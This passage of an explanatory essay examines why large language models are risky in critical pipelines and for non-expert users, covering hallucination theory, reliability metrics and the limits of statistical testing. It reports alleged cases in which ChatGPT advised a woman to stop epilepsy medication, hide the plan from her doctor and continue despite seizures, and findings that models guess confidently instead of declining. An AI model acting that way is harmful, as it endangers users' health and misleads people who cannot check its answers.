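# Limits of large language models in critical pipelines and as sources of authority for non-experts

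## Two uses of language models and what makes them risky

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text and produces an answer one piece at a time, picking each from a probability distribution. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. People use them to write, summarise, program and ask about nearly anything, and most of the time a mistake does little harm.

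Two kinds of use carry more risk. In the first, the model is an *upstream component*, meaning that later steps in a process use its output, often without the original material. For example, a doctor may read a model's summary of a hospital letter and never open the letter. In the second, the model serves a *non-expert user*, someone who does not know enough about the field to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. A cardiologist with a question about employment law is a non-expert user. Both uses matter most in a *critical task*, one in which a wrong result can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or other serious harm.

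### One case of each

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test and looked through his notes with him. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he then requested his full medical record and found the probable cause. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie, a tool that summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices, had left the tonsillitis out of its summary. The summary listed chest pain, shortness of breath, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of medicines with their doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

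Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the error and begun to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version. Once in the record, the entry looked like any other diagnosis. Noble called the slip a one-off human error. Another NHS worker replied that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions fit the facts.

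Something similar happens with AI scribes, software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a urologist's letter to an Australian patient's family doctor. The letter falsely stated that the patient was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney, so an invented fact had already become the basis for medical reasoning. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not work out how the error had got in. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, also found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). An audit in Ontario has examined the same kind of software.

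The example of a non-expert user is less certain, because it comes from a family's allegations in a lawsuit and not a court's findings. The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following a plan from ChatGPT for stopping her epilepsy drug. They also allege that the chatbot's messages directed her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue with it even when she had seizures, according to גואטה (2026) in *אל תספרי לרופא* (Hebrew for "Don't tell the doctor"). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor makes a similar complaint, and Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a man who was hospitalised with psychosis after consulting ChatGPT about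 cutting out table salt.

Cases like these show that something can happen, but not how often. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's count of over 230 million people using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, that would be about 230 people. Any benefits of the answers also grow with the number of users.

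### How a model produces an answer

The model starts from the text so far, including the user's question, which software has split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next. A short routine then picks one according to those probabilities, usually with some randomness. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the routine picks a marker that ends the answer or the answer reaches a length limit.

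Suppose a language model is writing a clinical note and has reached "The patient is allergic to". "Penicillin" often comes next in such sentences, so it will have a high probability unless earlier text lowers it. If the patient mentioned sulfa drugs ten minutes earlier, a good model will nearly always take that into account. When it doesn't, it writes "penicillin" in the same clinical tone and with the same correct grammar, and no step in the generation loop checks the sentence against the patient's actual allergies.

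The probabilities come from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to whatever actually came next in a huge collection of text. *Safe, responsible and effective use of LLMs*, from the industrial safety certifier DNV, explains that this teaches style so well because most sentences in the collection are grammatical, which makes grammar a strong pattern. Facts that many sources repeat also form strong patterns. A fact that occurs once leaves almost no pattern, but the model still has to generate something where that fact belongs.

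The result is usually called *hallucination*, meaning fluent output that states something false or unsupported as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

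The journal version of this work, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contains a theorem about how often this must happen. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors, and the task is to say which is which. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

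err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, and δ measures how far its probabilities are off overall, which pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot recognise a true birthday will generate false ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text. These results do not depend on mistakes in the training text, since the proof assumes there are none.

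The theorem covers models fresh from pretraining, which developers then train further, partly to reduce such errors. This helps, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward sounding confident. Most tests of LLMs also favour guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

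Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on what counts as hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says it is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all inputs. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output, which seems to include a refusal. For someone asking about a drug dose, a refusal is very different from a false number. Still, accuracy alone will not eliminate the problem, and much depends on whether the model can tell when it is uncertain.

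Current products often search the web or read documents before they answer. This puts relevant facts into the text the model works from, which makes a correct continuation more likely, but the model still generates the answer through the same loop.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

Hallucinations, which get most of the attention, are *errors of commission*, in which a model says or recommends something wrong. In an *error of omission*, it leaves out something that was needed. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* gives examples of both from an evaluation of four major chatbots. Some answers recommended giving infants water, which is unsafe, and others left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage.

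Omissions are probably worse than false statements for a reader who has only the answer. Somebody may notice that a false sentence looks odd, but an answer can leave out a warning and still be true in every sentence. The London patient's summary had both kinds of error. It wrongly included angina and left out tonsillitis, and a false diabetes entry eventually led to the discovery. If the software had only left out the tonsillitis, probably nobody would have noticed.

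Average accuracy scores can hide important omissions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that a study of six chatbots on chronic cough found an average accuracy of about 80%, but the models overlooked significant clinical information in each case.

### Capability and reliability

Imagine two programs that each summarise 1,000 hospital letters and get 950 right. Program A gets all 50 letters about children under two wrong and makes no other errors. Program B also makes 50 errors, but they can be in any of the letters.

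Both systems have a *capability*, or average performance on a set of tasks, of 95%. A doctors' practice would still much rather have A, because it can send the letters about small children to a member of staff and A will summarise the rest without error. With B, the practice would have to check all 1,000 summaries to find the 50 bad ones, and a random spot check of 100 would find about five. A will also summarise any 20 letters about older patients without error, while B's chance of doing so is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, if its errors are independent.

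The difference is in *reliability*, the probability of performing as required, without failure, under stated conditions of use. Reliability therefore depends on those conditions. For patients aged two and over, A's reliability is 100%. In a children's clinic where half the letters concern children under two, it falls to 50%, and B is the better choice. A buyer who is told only that a system is "95% accurate" doesn't learn which cases it gets wrong, which is what the buyer most needs to know.

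Real LLMs may not match either program exactly. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) argues that capability does not guarantee reliability, and adds a problem specific to upstream components: when a model fabricates something, later steps work on it without any error signal. An LLM that fails usually returns a well-written paragraph rather than the crash or error code that an ordinary program would often produce.

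### From GPT-2 to current models

In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 with a *model card*, a short document on what a model is for and where it falls short. Because such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction", OpenAI wrote, it did not "support use-cases that require the generated text to be true". It expected the main users to be AI researchers and practitioners, with writing help, fiction and entertainment as secondary uses. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, still quotes the card on its page for *GPT-2 Medium*. In the notes that accompany the code, OpenAI added that GPT-2's worst-case behaviours were "not well-understood" and urged careful evaluation before any safety-critical use.

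This caution was easy at the time, because nobody was about to use GPT-2 to write clinical notes. OpenAI itself reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and could do poorly on technical ones.

By 2023 the models were much better and the warnings had become broader. A column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, imagined that by 2024 people would conclude that GPT could never avoid awful mistakes and would "simply refrain from using GPT for any critical application". People did not refrain, and more than a billion now use AI. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Arguments based on what LLMs cannot do have become outdated. For instance, DNV cited scores of 0 to 36% for leading models on a planning benchmark, and it would be foolish to base an argument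 on those figures today.

The tendency to guess has lasted longer than the incapacity. Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring in the question. Under a rule equivalent to one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus three for a wrong one, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have since replaced these four, and SimpleQA asks about obscure matters (one question concerns the years in which Santa Anna was vice president), so the result is weak evidence about everyday requests. But these were among the most capable systems of their day, and they guessed too much even when told the penalty for a wrong answer.

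### The claim

The objection to using LLMs in critical tasks therefore has to be narrower than it was in 2023. The narrower objection is that some uses are unsuitable because failures are hard to predict, hard to test for, and hard for the recipient to notice. A model's average performance does not settle whether a use is suitable.

The three conditions create the risk together, so a use that avoids one of them may be fine. If failures are confined to a known type of case, people can take over those cases, as with program A. If enough realistic testing shows that serious errors are rarer than the task can tolerate, it matters less that nobody can predict where the next one will occur. If the recipient can easily check the output, as a programmer can with a small function and a good set of tests, a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes. DNV makes a related point about whether LLMs really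 reason or merely guess well, saying that how much this matters depends on the use and on how easily someone can check the answers.

So the claim is limited to particular uses of the technology, and those uses should be compared fairly with the alternatives. Tired doctors write bad notes, and a person without a chatbot may have only a search engine or a three-week wait for an appointment. Scribes may also help doctors themselves. Gefen cites a study of 263 physicians and other health professionals in six US health systems, in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The study had no control group and relied heavily on self-reports, so some of that drop may have other causes. Even a good part of it would be worth having, but it would have to be weighed against the errors that reach the notes.

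## Why the errors are hard to predict

If a program at a doctors' practice gets every letter about small children wrong, staff can handle those letters themselves. Finding out where an LLM fails is less useful, because it often doesn't keep failing in the same places. The same request can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday, a small change in the request can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and some mistakes occur on questions that look easy. A reliable warning from the model would make up for much of this, but a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong.

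### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) have tried to measure these problems separately from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* adapts methods for judging reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It applies them to AI *agents*, which are LLMs that can use tools to search the web, run code or change a booking. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics in total.

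| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the same task goes the same way each time | Outcome; kinds of action; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Failing tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score (a mix of the two) |
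| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

The researchers applied these metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or cancel bookings. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

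Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and had another model, GPT-4o, check the record for broken rules.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average hides rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, so an agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and behaves perfectly in the rest scores 0.99.

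Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

### The same request, a different answer

One reason two runs differ is that the software picks each token partly at random. Developers can often prevent this by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever a model allowed it, but outcomes still varied from run to run.

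The remaining variation comes mostly from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. The order of the additions inside a model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually too small to affect the output. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. An agent may then word a search slightly differently, open a different web page and give a different answer.

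To measure this, the researchers take the share of runs, p, in which an agent succeeds at a task. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's *outcome consistency* is the average over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent passes in 9 of 10 runs scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. One that it passes in 5 of 10 runs scores 0, the lowest possible score. Two runs of a task have the same outcome with probability (1 + score)/2, so they agree 82% of the time at a score of 0.64 and half the time, like two coin tosses, at a score of 0.

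Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result on every run, so a task that it always fails scores 1, the same as a task that it always passes. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. The first always passes the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second passes every task 60% of the time, and its consistency is 0.04. A buyer can safely hand over the 60 tasks that the first agent always passes, but none to the second.

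Five runs per task make the outcome consistency metric somewhat generous. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because a coin sometimes lands the same way five times in a row. Even so, all 15 models scored low. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

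Variation in a model's answers can reveal missing knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that lacks a fact may give incompatible answers when someone repeats the question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which the model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and declines to answer if they conflict. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, this reduced wrong answers from all four models they tested, but also removed some right ones. The safeguard cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and someone who asks a question only once gets no warning.

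### Small changes in the request

A model computes its probabilities from the exact text it is given, so any change to the text changes them. Most such changes are harmless. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many are not. The study used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words" or "no commas", and added nine variants of each request. Three variants only reword the request, three add an instruction that does not interfere with the original, and three slightly change the requirement, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

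Their metric, *reliable@10*, counts a case as passed only if the model passes the original request and all nine variants. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original requests but only 78.4% of the cases on reliable@10, so it failed at least one variant of about 18% of the requests it had handled correctly in their original form. On word-count requirements, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. Dong and colleagues suspect that word counts are difficult because models process tokens, which do not match words one for one.

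Part of this drop is arithmetic, since ten tests are harder to pass than one. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would have passed all ten in about 66% of cases. Its actual result was better, so its failures must have clustered in certain cases. Qwen3-32B's failures on word counts also clustered, since its result was 40% and independent failures would have given about 16%. Clustering makes a model's weaknesses easier to find. The metric is still a useful warning to an organisation that tests a system with one version of each request and then opens it to thousands of people who all write their own.

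Rewording alone caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the added instructions and 88.7% for the changed requirements. Varying a request causes more failures than repeating it. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, passed 92.1% of the original requests, 85.6% when it had to succeed in every one of several runs of the same request, and 71.0% when it had to pass all ten versions.

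Very small changes to a request can affect whether a model follows it. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 requests with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. They also put persona descriptions before the request. Some personas reduced reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and a message encouraging the model to follow instructions better did not help.

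In the Princeton tests, agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. Most models recovered well from timeouts and error messages, perhaps because these are easy to recognise. Rewording did little harm to most of the leading models on τ-bench, but it markedly reduced the accuracy of several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each task leaves the agent. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right one. An agent searching the open web can take a wrong first step and build on it. Many requests that non-experts bring to chatbots are probably closer to the open web search.

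### Mistakes on easy questions

An LLM's success on a hard task is poor evidence that it can do an easier one, because what is hard for a model depends on how it processes text and on what its training covered. People usually make this inference about each other, since someone who can do calculus can surely count to ten, and a junior doctor who handles a complicated case well will probably handle a simple one.

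Counting letters is a good example because the cause of the error is known. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right number. This weakness can therefore be remedied, but a user who did not know about tokens would have had no reason to expect it.

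In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for such mistakes in the leading models of January 2025. Developers tend to drop a benchmark once models reach about 95% on it, assuming that the remaining errors come from bad questions and wrong answer keys. Vendrow and colleagues checked this for fifteen older benchmarks, on topics such as school arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension. They gave each question to several models and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then deleted the ambiguous questions and corrected the wrong answer keys to produce what they called "platinum" benchmarks. Out of 300 arithmetic problems from the SVAMP benchmark, for example, they deleted 27 and corrected 3.

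The developers' assumption was about half right. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the benchmark. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model still made real mistakes. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Most of the models answered incorrectly. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

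These models are now nearly two years old, and their mistakes should not be held against current ones, but the measurement problem remains. If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, a model that scores 95% could be making no mistakes or quite a few. Nearly half of the airline tasks in τ-bench were faulty. When Rabanser and colleagues removed them, the models appeared both more accurate and better at judging their own performance, because a wrong answer key makes a model that is confident and right look overconfident.

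The mistake about the second event also shows that a weakness can be regular and still be unexpected until someone finds it.

### Confidence that does not track correctness

Unpredictable errors would matter less if people could use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. That requires both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

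A model's confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. For example, a program that summarises 95% of hospital letters correctly and attaches "95% confident" to every summary is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the bad summaries. To measure discrimination, researchers pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence. This fraction is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

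Before two small models answered a request, Dong and colleagues asked them how confident they were that they would follow it correctly. Their stated confidence was hardly better than guessing at separating successes from failures, scoring 0.549 for one model and 0.518 for the other. The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier on the numbers inside each model, and its predictions scored about 0.76 for both. So these models contained useful information about their likely failures that their stated confidence did not reflect.

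Larger and newer models are better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved clearly over the generations, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, a model's ability to pick out its own failures, improved somewhat on τ-bench, but from a low level. For most models, keeping only the tasks with the highest stated confidence still worked no better than keeping tasks at random. On GAIA, discrimination was modest for most models, but it had improved little and had got worse in some of the newest ones. Models have therefore improved more at estimating how often they fail than at recognizing which of their answers are wrong, and only the second ability helps someone decide whether to trust a single answer.

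### Why models guess

One explanation for poor warnings is that developers have had little reason to reward them. Kalai and colleagues argue this in three steps.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for an honest "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score that response lower than a fair answer with invented details.

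When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns 0. Any chance of being right therefore makes guessing the better strategy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it will get about 76 right and 24 wrong. If it declines whenever it does not know, it will get 70 right and none wrong, but rank lower. Students have the same incentive to answer every question in a multiple-choice exam that does not penalize wrong answers.

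Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which version of a model to release. They will therefore be reluctant to adopt a technique that reduces false answers but also lowers accuracy by a few points. The safeguard of answering twice, for example, made all four models more trustworthy but less accurate.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating it in the question, because a model can only adapt to stakes that are included in its input. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, and with t = 0.9 it loses 9. A trivia game could set t at zero, and a question about drug doses could set it very high.

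The calculation is hard to dispute, but it shows only that an incentive exists. It is less clear how much of the guessing in current products comes from benchmark scores and how much from other causes, such as users who dislike refusals. Differences between models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over the guessing.

The best evidence on those differences comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is really a guess rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

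In the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have a guess rate of 4%, meaning that they give a wrong answer, instead of declining, to 4% of the questions they do not get right. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score, guesses far more often. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 67. It therefore answers about 12% wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it does not get right. These are all leading models, so being advanced does not by itself explain a high guess rate.

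However, a low rate alone does not make a model useful. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that hardly ever gave a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, would do very well in a quiz, but a person with a legal problem and no lawyer might prefer a model that can answer fewer questions and indicates when it can't answer one.

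### Whether better models will solve the problem

One objection is that these problems are temporary. A model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, would answer correctly however a question was worded, and could truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. On this view, reliability will follow from improvements in accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for a perfect model but call it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect and researchers will keep making harder benchmarks. The argument about benchmarks is weak, because a doctors' practice does not switch to harder letters whenever models improve. If the task stays the same, accuracy on it can get close to 100%, and consistency then has to rise too. An agent with an average accuracy of 99% has an outcome consistency of at least about 0.96, however its failures are spread. For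 tasks where a 1% failure rate is acceptable, the objection is largely right.

The objection is less convincing for critical tasks, which often need much better than 99% reliability. The remaining failures can still be scattered, and a high test score does not measure how a model performs when users phrase things differently. So it matters which measures have been improving.

Models' factual knowledge has improved a great deal. When AA-Omniscience was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025) reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with the best at 13. The best score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. The best accuracy has risen to 79%, from the 57% that Artificial Analysis recorded for GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. Models also follow instructions more reliably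 across small variations than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 27.9% on reliable@10. In the Princeton tests, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Most of the remaining violations were minor, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds.

Recent leading models did not reliably improve on outcome consistency across both sets of tasks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more between runs. If so, greater capability could make consistency worse until accuracy is high enough to reduce the variation. Discrimination on open-ended tasks has not improved much either, and sensitivity to rewording has fallen only modestly.

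The finding of small overall gains needs careful interpretation. Most models already handled broken tools and changed formats almost perfectly, so these parts of the average had little room to rise. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, and each benchmark used only one way of connecting the model to its tools. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. The results for individual metrics are more informative than the overall score, and they do not show that all the metrics improve together.

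Updating to a better model can also make errors harder to predict. Vinay lists changes of model version among the causes of failure in working systems, since an update can break behaviour that used to be stable. A practice that has spent a year learning which letters its software gets wrong may find after an update that the software makes fewer mistakes, but on different letters.

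## Why testing cannot easily show that failures are rare

A doctors' practice could accept software whose next mistake nobody can predict if it had good evidence that serious mistakes were rare. Testing cannot easily provide that evidence, because most tests of LLMs serve another purpose, and the rarer a failure must be, the more tests are needed to show that it is that rare.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

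Developers often test software to find faults and fix them, so they choose hard, unusual or suspicious cases. A buyer wants to know how often the software will fail in use, which requires test cases that resemble that use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls these debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares them to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats whatever the learner finds difficult, and a driving exam.

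A developer can fix many faults without making software noticeably more reliable. E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, testers may collect a hundred clever prompts that make a chatbot go wrong, and the developer may fix all of those failures. If real users hardly ever write such prompts, the chatbot will fail about as often as before.

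Many public benchmarks are closer to debug testing, since their tasks are selected and often difficult. The Princeton group's reliability metrics also come from fixed sets of tasks, so they can't give a failure rate for a particular doctors' practice.

Such a rate depends on the *operational profile*, the distribution of requests and conditions in actual use. For software that summarises hospital letters, this would include how many letters are typed, scanned or handwritten, and which hospitals send them. Testers also need an *oracle*, a procedure for deciding whether a result is a failure. It might be an automatic check, or a doctor who compares each summary with its letter.

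The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that a system fails on the next request from its operational profile:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over all possible requests x. P(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and F(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. In ordinary software F(x) is usually 0 or 1, because the same input under the same conditions gives the same result. With an LLM, F(x) can be anything in between.

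Suppose the software fails on 1 in 10,000 typed letters, 1 in 1,000 scanned ones and 1 in 20 handwritten ones. In a practice where 90% of letters are typed, 9% scanned and 1% handwritten, the PFD is 0.00009 + 0.00009 + 0.0005, or roughly 1 in 1,500. In a practice where 81% are typed, 9% scanned and 10% handwritten, the same software has a PFD of about 1 in 190.

### What a run of perfect tests proves

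Suppose a system passes n tests without a single failure. Assume that the tests are independent, that they come from the operational profile and that the oracle is always right. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

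p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. The computer time for such tests is often cheap, but somebody has to check the answers. The last column below is based on an expert taking ten minutes per answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
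| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 hours |

Testing can also fail to show that a system is reliable enough, even when it is better than required. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. Testers who allow for one failure need about 4,700 tests to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

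### The argument from aviation

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of requests. Civil aviation requires certain systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Such a strict requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

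Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, made the same argument that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one.

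Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. By similar reasoning, a practice that has seen 3,000 correct summaries and knows nothing else about the software should expect about even odds of at least one error in the next 3,000.

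Aircraft still fly with software because regulators accept other evidence. The aviation guidelines of the time called for good development practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

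Still, the builders of conventional safety software can keep it simple, change it little between versions, and sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification. LLM builders mostly lack these options, because a model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can fully specify a good answer to a medical question. An argument that failures are rare therefore has to rely more on testing for an LLM than for an autopilot.

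### What breaks the bound for language models

The limit of 3/n holds only if the tests match real use, each test adds new information, and the system stays the same.

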